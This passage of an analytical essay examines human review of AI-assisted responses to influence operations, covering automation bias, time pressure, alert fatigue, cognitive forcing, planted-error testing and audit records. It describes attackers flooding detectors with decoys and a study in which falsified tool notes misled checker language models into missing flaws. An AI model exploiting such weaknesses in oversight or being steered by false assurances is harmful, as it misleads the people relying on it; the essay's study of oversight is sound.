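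Influence operations provide little of either, because opponents change their methods deliberately and the truth often stays hidden. How much the duty officer learns depends on which mistake she makes:

- If she approves a rebuttal of an authentic video, journalists or survivors may expose the error within days.
- If she approves an accusation against the wrong government, the denial will sound much like the denial a guilty government would issue, so she may never find out.
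- If she dismisses a real campaign as ordinary passengers' posts, the file is closed, and nobody investigates it again unless something goes badly wrong.

EEAS leaves most of the incidents it records unattributed, so an analyst often lacks even an official conclusion to compare with her own. She may go years without a clear verdict on her attributions and still grow more confident. Agreement with the software is a poor substitute for feedback, because if she usually accepts its conclusions and nobody contradicts them, her record will look excellent whatever the true error rate.

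This weakens the argument that a ministry can rely on experience to keep m low. An officer who has handled 500 alerts does not learn how good her decisions are unless someone has checked which alerts were right. The participants in the aircraft experiments were at least told immediately how they had done in each of their five practice rounds. The officer may still know the region's politics and the software's usual behaviour well, which should help her spot an implausible claim.

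### Rejecting the machine when it is right

People can also trust a machine too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer one's own judgement to an algorithm's advice even when the algorithm is more reliable. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The ship's recordings show that the airliner was climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

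Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it afterwards, even when it did better than a human. A duty officer who reacted this way might dismiss a correct warning about the ferry video because last month's warning had been false. Beck and colleagues found no such reaction when they made the AI's first three suggestions all wrong for some participants and all right for others. The difference had no meaningful effect on how participants handled the remaining suggestions.

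The two results may be compatible. Nobody told the participants in the emissions study that the first three figures were wrong, so some of them presumably never noticed. A ministry usually learns of its detector's worst errors from the newspapers, while most of the detector's correct warnings get no attention. Officers could therefore come to distrust a system that is right far more often than they are, which is what an attacker intends when using decoys to discredit a detector.

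It is harder to say how often people reject correct advice. Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in about 45% of trials among both cadets and civilians, and conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to take good advice. But they counted everyone who kept an answer after receiving correct advice, which seems to include people who had agreed with the AI from the start, so the figure cannot be used as a rate of distrust. The emissions study has one clearer case. The AI's figure for BlackBerry was correct, but reviewers had to know the difference between two accounting methods to recognise this, and only 21% got it right. Most of the rest probably lacked that knowledge rather than trust in the AI, so more favourable attitudes to AI would have helped them only by chance.

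Sceptics approve fewer of the machine's mistakes but reject more of its good advice, so which reviewer is better depends on how much harm a mistaken response would do. Suppose a sceptical officer approves 20% of false alarms and rejects 30% of real campaigns, while a trusting officer approves 40% and rejects 10%. Half of the cases they see are real. On the earlier figures, rejecting a real campaign does 40 units more harm than approving the response to it. The sceptic's extra rejections therefore add an average of 4 units of harm per case, while the trusting officer's extra approvals add a tenth of F, the harm from a mistaken response.

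| Response | F | Trusting officer's extra approvals | Sceptic's extra rejections | Cheaper reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removable label | 10 | 1 | 4 | Trusting |
| Public rebuttal | 100 | 10 | 4 | Sceptical |
| Accusation against a government | 1,000 | 100 | 4 | Sceptical |

Ideally, a ministry would assign accusations to its most sceptical officers and labels to colleagues who trust the software. But it may do the reverse if the officials who championed the system are also the ones senior enough to sign an accusation.

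## What do time pressure and volume do to the decision?

If a ministry gives the ferry case to its most sceptical officer but allows her only two minutes, it may lose the benefit of her scepticism. How long she can safely take depends on how fast the video spreads and how much a later rebuttal would achieve, but she may get less time than that if many other alerts are waiting.

### How fast does a correction have to be?

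The most detailed measurements come from Community Notes on X. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) followed 237,677 posts for 36 hours each. On average, half of a post's reposts came within about six hours, but the median note appeared after 18.1 hours. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (2024) similarly found that half of retweets came in the first five hours and 80% in the first 16.

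Notes reduced the reposts made after they appeared by 62% on average, but reduced a post's total reposts by only 15%. Chuai and colleagues estimate that notes displayed two hours after posting would have cut the total by 53%, and that notes displayed after 24 hours would have had no significant effect. Earlier notes also reduced the remaining reposts by more (68% for notes displayed after four to eight hours, 46% after 20 to 24 hours), though posts that get late notes may be harder cases.

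These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of a response's effect is lost while it waits for human review. If a note at hour two prevents 53% of all reposts, and notes prevent 62% to 68% of the reposts that follow them, then between 14% and 22% of reposts happen in the first two hours. If those reposts are spread evenly, 5% to 7% of all reposts happen in the duty officer's forty minutes. The illustrative values for the deferral rule assumed that delay loses a fifth of what a response could save. On these figures, a review would take about two hours to lose that much.

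The estimate is for a typical post, and some posts peak within the first hour. It also covers only reposts in English on one platform. Chuai and colleagues did not measure what people believed, so their results don't show whether a correction at hour two changes more minds than one at hour ten.

Using software to draft Community Notes would not remove all of the delay. For posts about health, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours until somebody wrote the first note and another 7.2 hours until the raters reached a verdict. *Better with Experience* (2026) points out that faster drafting does not remove the second wait. A ministry has one officer instead of X's crowd of raters, so its second wait could be forty minutes.

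Ordinary users are often faster than either. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that 99.3% of posts that later displayed a note had received a fact-checking comment within two hours. But 79% of a sample of posts that never attracted a note or a request for one had also received such a comment in that time, so a comment is weak evidence that a post is false. Software could collect the comments for the officer, who might find the ferry operator's reply among them.

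### The burning aircraft carrier

The ferry video has a close parallel in the war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, when forged images showed the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln on fire. An opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *Iran Is Building the Disinformation Architecture of the Future*, claims that the images reached millions of views before US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, "had drafted its first denial". It concludes that the disinformation system moved faster than any government could react.

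The article gives no times or view counts, but news reports allow a partial check. On 1 March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had hit the carrier with four ballistic missiles. *Iran Fires Missiles at U.S. Aircraft Carrier U.S. Says No Close Miss* (Thairath Online, 2026), stamped 14:52 GMT that day, contains both the claim and CENTCOM's denial. *Iran claims to have hit USS Abraham Lincoln, US issues denial* (Kostina and Tyshchenko, 2026) reported the claim, probably at 15:02 GMT, and added the denial as an update. If the timestamps belong to the versions described here, some newsrooms were still picking up the claim after the denial was public. None of these reports gives the hour of the Guards' statement, so the exact gap between claim and denial is unknown.

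The forged images may well have had millions of views by the time CENTCOM denied the story, since the denial came about a day after the strikes began. The best available count does not settle this because it dates from roughly a day after the denial. PolitiFact reported that one post saying the carrier had sunk had 8 million views by midday on 2 March. A false story can therefore keep a huge audience after an official answer, and a faster answer might reduce that problem but would not remove it.

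CENTCOM's statement was short: "The Lincoln was not hit. The missiles launched didn't even come close." CENTCOM added that the carrier was still launching aircraft. Like the ferry draft about the ship's position, the statement did not depend on how the images were made, so it rebutted every picture of the burning carrier. Full Fact's *AI image of the USS Abraham Lincoln on fire shared online* traced one of these pictures to Google's AI tools by its watermark.

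Iran's military claimed another successful strike on the ship on 25 March, according to 19FortyFive's *Iran Says It Hit the USS Abraham Lincoln with Cruise Missiles*. In September, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows American Carrier On Fire After Iranian Missile Attack* (2026) debunked a video that had been online since at least March but was circulating as new. Speed helps when a story keeps returning like this. Once a person has approved a statement, software can find later copies of the same video and attach the statement within seconds, as long as somebody checks that the new caption makes the same claim.

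CENTCOM took longer to respond to a different kind of story. On 13 August it rejected press reports of deaths and suicidal thoughts among the carrier's crew, which it said had appeared over the previous 48 hours. NDTV Profit's *US Military Denies Reports Of Sailor Deaths, Health Concerns* (2026) notes that the statement did not directly address complaints about living conditions. Some of the reports cited sailors, and a commander can't check claims about a crew's health as quickly as he can check whether a missile hit his ship.

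The argument for responding at machine speed is stronger when the fakes are considered together. Dale (2026), in *Fake explosions, fake missiles, fake troops*, reported that clips and pictures experts identified as AI-made drew tens of millions of views in less than two weeks, and that new ones appeared far faster than people could debunk them. No staff can investigate each clip separately, but many fakes share a source or a claim. According to News Ghana's *AI Fake War Videos Flood Social Media as Iran Conflict Escalates*, X's head of product said that one operator in Pakistan had run 31 hacked accounts and renamed them "Iran War Monitor" or something similar the day before the strikes. A reviewer who recognised that pattern could deal with all 31 accounts in one decision.

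Instant answers from a machine were sometimes worse than no answer. Geo News' *Fake Iran war videos amass millions of views as AI misinformation explodes* reports that when users asked Grok whether war videos were authentic, it labelled AI-made footage as real in many cases.

### What a clock does to the reviewer

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave 316 people a series of logic puzzles. Each puzzle described a sick alien's symptoms and a set of rules, and participants had to pick a medicine. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants worked with a timer and a recommended time of one minute per puzzle.

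| | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Score without AI advice | 66% | 51% |
| Score with AI advice shown from the start | 77% | 74% |
| Bad advice that people followed | 41% | 59% |
| Seconds per puzzle with advice | 76 | 41 |

"Bad advice" includes the inferior medicines, which earned half a point. The AI alone would have scored about 70%. People using its advice scored seven points higher than that without the timer and four points higher with it, so a manager who looked only at their scores would underestimate the timer's harm. If duty officers followed false alarms at these rates, the range of probabilities in which the deferral rule favours asking them would shrink from 0.52–0.84 to 0.61–0.78.

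The AI also named the symptom behind each recommendation, which participants could easily check against the rules, but people in a hurry still followed more bad advice. Similarly, a "fastest check" in the ferry report is useful only if the officer has the five minutes it takes.

Longer explanations may worsen the decision by using up time. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on the AI more, mostly when it was wrong, and did not meaningfully change accuracy. The most persuasive explanations also slowed people down considerably.

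In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without a timer. They did not follow significantly more bad advice in the timed shifts. People seemed to keep working quickly after the timer was removed, which may explain the small difference. An officer who has spent the morning clearing labels at one a minute might review an accusation just as quickly in the afternoon.

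Experts may react differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Half of the images came with a time limit. In about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert abandoned a correct assessment after seeing a wrong one from the AI. This share is lower than m would be, because it counts all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right. The time limit did not make such reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger and increased the AI's influence on the experts' estimates. For an officer who can only approve or refuse, that added influence matters when it changes her decision.

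Researchers disagree about whether time pressure makes people rely more on tools. *Offloading Score* (2026) calls the evidence that it does "robust", whereas Rosbach and colleagues call the findings mixed and cite one study in each direction. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment in which people with more time were more likely to give up their first decision and accept the AI's advice.

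The order of events could explain part of the disagreement. If the advice is on the screen from the start, accepting it is the quickest way to finish. But a person who has already decided finishes fastest by keeping her answer, so time pressure may reduce her reliance on the advice. Swaroop and colleagues' results fit this only partly, because people who answered before seeing the advice still followed slightly more bad advice with a timer (44%) than without one (36%). Most situation reports put the recommendation at the top, where a hurried reader is likely to accept it.

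More time does not guarantee better judgement. Participants in *Raising the Stakes* (2025) deliberated longer when more depended on the answer, but they also deferred more to the AI when it was wrong, though this was only a trend. Even so, a ministry should be cautious about assuming that its staff will check a serious case carefully.

### NATO's planners and the fabricated video

A NATO experiment in late 2025 came much closer to the duty officer's situation, but its results are hard to use. It tested how AI-generated content affects military planning. Reality Defender, a firm that sells deepfake detection, supplied the fakes. *Reality Defender Joins NATO's Cognitive Warfare Experimentation*, by the firm's head of public sector business, Kyra Rauschenbach, is the only detailed account.

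Experienced planners received verified situation reports that a fictional region posed no imminent threat, but they also saw a fabricated news video that suggested otherwise. According to Rauschenbach, they repeatedly ignored the accurate reports and ordered military action because of the video. She attributes this to deepfakes combined with time pressure, and concludes that armed forces need automated detection at every level of command.

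If the account is accurate, it shows that experienced planners can make this mistake. It doesn't show how often, because Rauschenbach does not say how many planners took part or how many followed the video. She describes no group that had more time or saw no video, so the effects of time pressure and of the video are unknown. She also describes no group that used a detector, and the recommendation to buy one would require that comparison. Planners in an exercise may also expect a crisis, and some may have ordered an attack because they assumed the scenario called for one.

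NATO does not appear to have published its own results. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Advancing Innovation* (2025) explains that the programme behind the experiment uses rapid trials to speed up projects, which confirms the setting but not the finding. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness* repeats the company's post, so it is not an independent source.

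The claim is still worth testing because the experiments on automation bias did not cover the failure it describes. The planners set aside written analysis in favor of a vivid picture. The ferry report links to the full clip so that the officer can judge it herself, and watching a ship fire on passengers might influence her more than a log entry that places the ship 60 nautical miles away.

### Five minutes per alert

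The officer with one case and forty minutes is in a comfortable position. Suppose instead that a detector screens 20,000 clusters of posts a day, of which 100 are real campaigns. It catches 90% of the real ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

- real campaigns flagged: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- false alarms: 0.02 × 19,900 = 398
- total alerts: 488, of which 18% are real

Five reviewers working eight hours each have 2,400 minutes, or 4.9 minutes per alert. Real campaigns are so rare that even a detector with a 2% error rate produces more than four false alarms for each real one.

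Now suppose an attacker adds 1,000 decoys and all of them trigger alerts. The table shows the effect, along with two changes the ministry might make.

| | Alerts | Share that are real | Minutes per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 488 | 18% | 4.9 |
| Wrongly flags 1% instead of 2% | 289 | 31% | 8.3 |
| Ten reviewers instead of five | 488 | 18% | 9.8 |
| Original system with 1,000 decoys | 1,488 | 6% | 1.6 |
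| 1,000 decoys, wrongly flags 1% | 1,289 | 7% | 1.9 |
| 1,000 decoys, ten reviewers | 1,488 | 6% | 3.2 |

A more accurate detector helps a great deal on an ordinary day but hardly at all against decoys that still get past it. Reading the fuller ferry report takes about two minutes, and calling the operator takes another five. At seven minutes per alert, the ministry would need eight reviewers on an ordinary day and 22 during the decoy attack.

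Reviewers also have to be more careful when volume rises. With the earlier illustrative costs, a timely response to a real campaign saves 40, a review costs 1 and a mistaken rebuttal costs 100. If reviewers approve all 90 real campaigns, they save 3,600, less 488 for the reviews. About 31 mistaken rebuttals, or 8% of the 398 false alarms, would cancel the remainder. During the decoy attack, 21 would be enough, or 1.5% of the false alarms. The lowest estimate of m in the experiments was at least 8%, for the West Point cadets, and they had no such queue. On these assumptions, the ministry might do better to ignore the detector than to publish every rebuttal its reviewers approve. Reviewers could make more mistakes with removable labels, because each mistake costs only 10. They could approve 78% of the false alarms on an ordinary day, and 15% during the attack, before the labels did more harm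 than good.

Reviewers who average 4.9 minutes per case may still be dividing their time sensibly. If they could dismiss 300 obvious false alarms in one minute each, they would have 11 minutes for each of the other cases. Decoys would take up some of that time if they resembled real campaigns closely enough to need a longer review.

The average also assumes a steady flow of alerts. With five reviewers spread over three shifts, only one or two are on duty at a time. If a war starts and 100 alerts arrive within an hour, two reviewers spending 4.9 minutes per alert will need about four hours to clear them. By then a typical post has received nearly half of its eventual reposts, so the queue can cause a significant delay even though forty minutes of review did not.

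### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that sets in when people receive many alerts and most of them are false. Time pressure tends to make a reviewer accept the recommendation in front of her, but alert fatigue can have the opposite effect and lead her to reject the next alert without reading it.

Dismissing an alert is usually correct, which reinforces that habit. A reviewer who dismissed every alert would be right 82% of the time in the original system and 94% of the time during the decoy attack. The calculation above leaves out the real campaigns she would dismiss. If tired reviewers rejected a fifth of the 90 real campaigns, the ministry would lose 720 of the 3,600 it could have saved, as much as it would lose from about seven mistaken rebuttals.

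The timed experiments provide little evidence about fatigue. Swaroop and colleagues' participants worked for 20 minutes, and the pathologists assessed 20 images in each round. Each reviewer in the original system handles about 98 alerts a day, and about 298 when the decoys arrive. Neither experiment shows how m, the share of real campaigns that reviewers reject, changes between the fifth alert of a shift and the ninety-fifth.

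## What helps reviewers catch errors, and how can an organisation test them?

A ministry that wants to know how its reviewers handle the ninety-fifth alert of a shift will have to test them itself. It can also change how they work, such as by asking for their own judgement first or giving important cases to two people. Researchers have tested some of these changes, and most of the gains were modest.

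### Deciding before seeing the advice

An officer who reads "forged" first may never form her own view of the ferry video. Cognitive forcing means designing the process so that she has to think before accepting the machine's answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions in an experiment with 199 online participants, who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others, in the forcing versions, either chose first and could then revise, clicked a button to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it.

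| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing recovered just under half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. With the deferral rule's illustrative costs, reducing m from 0.64 to 0.48 would widen the range in which asking a person has the lowest cost from 0.63–0.76 to 0.56–0.82.

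Accuracy across all meals hardly changed, so people's losses on good advice must have roughly offset their gains on bad advice. The averages imply that their accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on the meals where the AI was right. A ministry should accept that loss in return for catching more of the AI's errors when the decision is whether to accuse a government, but probably not when it is whether to apply a label that can be removed.

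The three versions did not differ significantly, so a simple wait may work as well as asking for a decision first. A 30-second wait matters little to an officer with forty minutes. But across the 488 daily alerts in the earlier example, it would take four of the reviewers' 40 working hours unless they could read the evidence while they waited.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments that held back part of an explanation so that people would work out the rest. People given the partial explanation followed fewer wrong suggestions than people given none, but a full explanation worked better still. *Who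 Does What?* cites research in which forcing made automation bias worse.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested questions instead of delays. In the study, 214 people reviewed AI-written drafts, each with the plan the AI had followed. Three of the five tasks contained planted errors. One group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, and another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

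According to the paper's summary, the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. But the group asked that question significantly outperformed only the "what if" group, not the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the control group (an odds ratio of 0.45), which contradicts the summary. Participants found the two questions together more helpful than either one alone, although asking both did not help, so a ministry should not choose a review screen by asking its officers which one they like.

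### Making approval as much work as refusal

In the emissions experiment, half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. Beck and colleagues found that this requirement made people accept more of the wrong figures and raise fewer false objections. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. The requirement mainly made people more willing to approve, presumably because approving took one click and rejecting meant entering a correction.

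Many approval processes probably require officers to explain a refusal but not an approval. An officer who refuses the ferry rebuttal, for example, has to explain herself to colleagues who want it published. The ministry could reverse this by asking for a written reason with every approval. "The operator told me at 20:52 that no ferry had reported gunfire" takes a minute to write and describes a check that could have led her to refuse. Choosing "Evidence reviewed" from a menu would only add a click, without recording what she checked.

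The evidence that written reasons help reviewers catch errors is indirect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of automation bias seems to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. An officer who expects someone to read her reason may therefore check more. She may also have a language model write it, in which case the ministry learns nothing about her own reasoning. Writing reasons for 300 labels would take five hours at one minute each, so requiring them is practical only for consequential steps.

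### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each approve 40% of the machine's mistakes and their errors are independent, both will approve only 16%. In practice, they will tend to miss the same cases, so a second reviewer helps least with the kinds of error the first most often misses. Suppose half of a system's mistakes are like the wrong digits in the emissions experiment (18% accepted) and half are like the broken rules (69%). One reviewer would approve about 44% of them. Squaring that gives 19% for two reviewers, but the correct figure is 25% because both often miss the broken rules.

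Reviewers also lose independence if one sees the other's decision first. The ministry should have them decide separately, and it would gain more by also giving them different evidence. One officer could read the ship's log while the other phones the ferry operator.

A second review doubles the staff time. It also blocks more good responses if either reviewer can refuse. If each independently rejects 10% of real campaigns, together they will reject 19%. The EU AI Act applies its two-person rule only to biometric identification, and a ministry might require a second review only for accusations.

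### Training on known failures

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors who received unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on the other three cases, the errors lowered scores by about 23 percentage points on the cases that contained them.

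The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped, but 20 hours of it did not make doctors immune. Training people to recognise their own biases has also had mixed results. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, this training reduced diagnostic errors among mental health professionals in one randomised trial, but training in forcing strategies did not reduce errors among medical students in another study.

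Both kinds of training are general. A duty officer may have more use for a short list of the ways her own system fails. She might learn from it that the detector mistakes union members for bots when they paste the same text, or that it has twice matched a video to the wrong evening's log. Reading the list takes ten minutes a month. The ministry has to find the failures first and revise the list whenever the software changes, and officers may become less alert to failures not on it.

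### Approving responses in advance and limiting the queue

The ministry can also do some of the reviewing in advance. Lawyers, diplomats and the navy could approve a set of statements, each with conditions for its use, an expiry date and a person who can withdraw it. For example, the ministry could be allowed to say that a ship was not in the area if the log covers the time claimed and the navy has released the position. On the night of the ferry video, the officer would then only have to check whether those conditions hold.

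This saves hours during an incident but does not make her better at catching errors. She could still accept a log entry from the wrong time, and the approved wording would make the mistake look official. Advance approval reduces the harm mainly when the text is true in many circumstances, as a holding statement is. It can do damage if software picks the statement, because people approved the wording for situations they imagined, not for the actual one.

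A limit on cases per shift protects the time reviewers have for each check. At seven minutes per alert, five reviewers can handle about 340 of the 488 alerts in a day, and the ministry has to decide what happens to the other 150 or so. Most of those will be false alarms if the software ranks alerts well, but they will include real campaigns if an attacker can make decoys rank highly.

The right limit is uncertain. Beck and colleagues found that, after adjusting for other factors, people who spent longer on the task accepted fewer wrong figures but made more false objections. The raw correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. A ministry could find its own limit by comparing reviewers' error rates early and late in a shift.

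### A second model as checker

A language model can check a situation report in seconds, at any hour, but it may rely on the first system's output much as a person would. Liu and Gao (2026) tested this in *Trusting the Tool* with models that looked for security flaws in code. Each model received a piece of code and notes from an analysis tool. The researchers had falsified some of the notes to report either that a missing safety check was present (a false assurance) or that an existing one was missing (a false alarm). The models could have refuted either claim by reading the code.

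The study covered eleven model configurations from four companies. Compared with true notes about the same code, false assurances lowered the detection rate for real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and sometimes raised it, because the model looked for the check that was said to be missing and found it. One DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When the researchers asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could recognise a false assurance but usually did not check for one unless asked.

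Telling the models to treat assurances as unverified initially raised accuracy by 18 points, but on new code the gain was smaller and no longer statistically significant. A separate call that checked each claim and showed the model the refuted ones worked better. Under false assurances, it raised accuracy from 54% to 66% for the DeepSeek model and from 78% to 84% for an Alibaba model, though the Alibaba gain was not statistically significant.

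In the ferry report, the dangerous sentence would be "The log has been checked against the time of the attack", because a checking model may accept it without investigating. The model would probably investigate "No log entry covers the time of the attack". The ministry should therefore have the model compare each claim with its source before judging the whole report. This doubles the number of model calls but adds little delay.

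Not all of these findings carry over from code to situation reports. Code contains the evidence needed to refute a false note, but a model cannot tell from a log whether the navy falsified it. Liu and Gao tested only models from Chinese companies, mostly with built-in reasoning switched off, so other systems may be less trusting. They did not test people, but an officer who sees "checked" may plausibly also stop looking for errors, and the Dianping experiment suggests that a tick from a second model could make this worse.

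### What an approval rate hides

A ministry will want to know whether the measures it adopts work, and it already has the approval rate. Suppose a system makes 500 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and the reviewer approves 490. If the ten she rejected were all wrong, she caught 10 of the 50 errors (20%) and approved the other 40.

The same approval rate of 98% fits very different reviewers:

| Wrong recommendations among the 500 | Wrong ones among her ten refusals | Errors caught |
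|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 50 | 10 | 20% |
| 50 | 1 | 2% |

The result in the last row roughly matches what the reviewer would achieve by refusing one case in fifty without reading any. Overall accuracy is hardly more informative. A reviewer who caught ten of the 50 errors would be right 92% of the time, compared with 90% for one who approved everything.

Fifty errors are also too few for a precise estimate. If the reviewer catches 20% of them, the 95% interval for her catch rate runs from about 11% to 33%, which puts m, the share she misses, between 67% and 89%. With the illustrative costs, asking a person is worthwhile only if m is no more than 77%, so the ministry could not tell whether to consult her.

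A minimum refusal rate would not solve the problem. A perfect reviewer would approve 90% of these recommendations, and she should approve more as the system improves. Reviewers could meet the minimum by refusing good recommendations.

### Planting errors

Using the table requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. In live work, the ministry mostly finds out about refusals, because refused cases get discussed, while a mistaken approval may never be discovered. The ministry can have specialists recheck a random sample of approvals, but for many influence operations even they will not establish the truth.

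Planted errors avoid this difficulty. The ministry takes a real report, changes a detail so that the recommendation is wrong, and puts it in the normal queue. It might replace the ship's log entry with one from two hours earlier. The software blocks publication if the officer approves, and somebody tells her the result afterwards, which gives her some of the feedback that the work rarely provides. *Human review*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), similarly suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information.

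The test should include different kinds of errors. If they are all mistyped dates, officers will do well, but the ministry will learn little about whether they notice when a correct log entry does not support the conclusion. The errors should also be rare. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the mammography experiment described earlier began with ten correct suggestions to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The doctors in Pakistan faced errors in half of their cases. Tests with errors this frequent would probably overstate how well an officer catches errors when the system is usually right.

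Testing takes a long time when errors are rare. An officer who catches two of ten planted errors has a catch rate between 6% and 51%. If she catches 40 of 200, the range narrows to 15% to 26%, but an officer who handles one serious case a night would notice a test that planted that many errors within a year. The ministry can pool results across officers or use exercises, though people behave differently when they know they are in an exercise.

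Pooling reviewers' results hides differences between them. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), most of the reviewers who labelled medical text with a machine's help accepted between 10% and 20% of its incorrect labels, but one accepted 58%. Reviewers who accepted many incorrect labels also tended to accept suggestions that marked the wrong piece of text. One careless reviewer could therefore account for many of a small team's mistakes, and a test with one kind of error may help identify that person.

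### Separating skill from readiness to approve

A reviewer can catch more errors by getting better at recognising them or by refusing more of everything. To tell these apart, the ministry also needs recommendations that it knows to be right. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, then gives two measures:

skill: d′ = z(H) − z(R)

readiness to approve: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(R)]

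H is the share of wrong recommendations the reviewer refuses, and R is the share of right ones she refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If d′ is zero, she cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones. If c is positive, she approves a larger share of the wrong recommendations than she refuses of the right ones.

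| Officer | Wrong ones refused (H) | Right ones refused (R) | Skill (d′) | Readiness to approve (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| B | 80% | 15% | 1.88 | 0.10 |
| C | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |

Officers A and B are about equally skilled, but B is more willing to refuse and would be a better choice for reviewing accusations. Officer C catches as many errors as A but refuses six times as many good recommendations. Telling C to be more careful would probably make C refuse even more, so C needs better evidence or training.

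The same distinction explains why requiring corrections had so little effect on accuracy in the emissions experiment. The requirement changed how readily people approved, and wrong acceptances and false objections moved in opposite directions. Beck and colleagues could see this because they scored the two kinds of error separately.

The reviewer who refused ten of 500 recommendations, all of them wrong, has a d′ of about 2.2 and a c of about 1.9, after a standard correction for her never refusing a good one. She seems more skilled than any of the officers in the table, but far too ready to approve. She may instead have checked one case in five carefully, caught every mistake in those and approved the rest unread. The formulas cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a record of what she opened might.

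### The records an audit needs

ICO advises organisations to log what reviewers decide, including when they challenge or override the system and what they considered. For an influence-response system, an auditor would also need:

- the report exactly as the officer saw it, with the versions of the software and the model
- when the case reached her, when she decided, and how many others were waiting
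- which evidence she opened and whom she called
- her own judgement, if the system asked for one before showing its advice
- her decision, her reason and any changes to the draft
- what eventually proved true, how anyone established it, and which cases remain unresolved
- a random sample of cases that the software never sent to a person

The ministry should keep the list of planted errors from the officers and from whoever marks the results. *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for the trial in Pakistan, similarly has reviewers score the doctors' answers without knowing which advice each doctor had received.

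A record of clicks can show that an officer opened the ship's log, but not that she read it. If her manager counts clicks, she will learn to click every link. If the ministry punishes reviewers for missed errors, they will refuse more often to protect themselves. Their catch rate will then rise, but their ability to tell errors from sound cases (d′) will stay the same.

### Who takes the blame

Critics of human oversight think it often protects the organisation more than the public. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator to the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. When an automated system fails, the nearest person takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

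The ferry officer could easily end up in this position. Suppose she has five minutes, a ranked list of responses and a log entry from the wrong hour. She approves the rebuttal, survivors then show that the attack was real, and the ministry announces that a member of staff failed to follow procedure. The announcement would be true because she signed the approval, but her signature would also draw attention away from whoever set the length of the queue.

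In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 human oversight policies. He argued that people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them, so the policies can make the use of flawed software seem justified.

Neither argument implies that software should publish accusations by itself, since removing the officer would not make the ministry more accountable. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and would give the public a chance to review that case before the agency went ahead.

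British regulators already consider more than whether a person was involved in some decisions about individuals. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who clicks to reject candidates the software has scored poorly, without weighing up their applications. ICO treats those rejections as solely automated. ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

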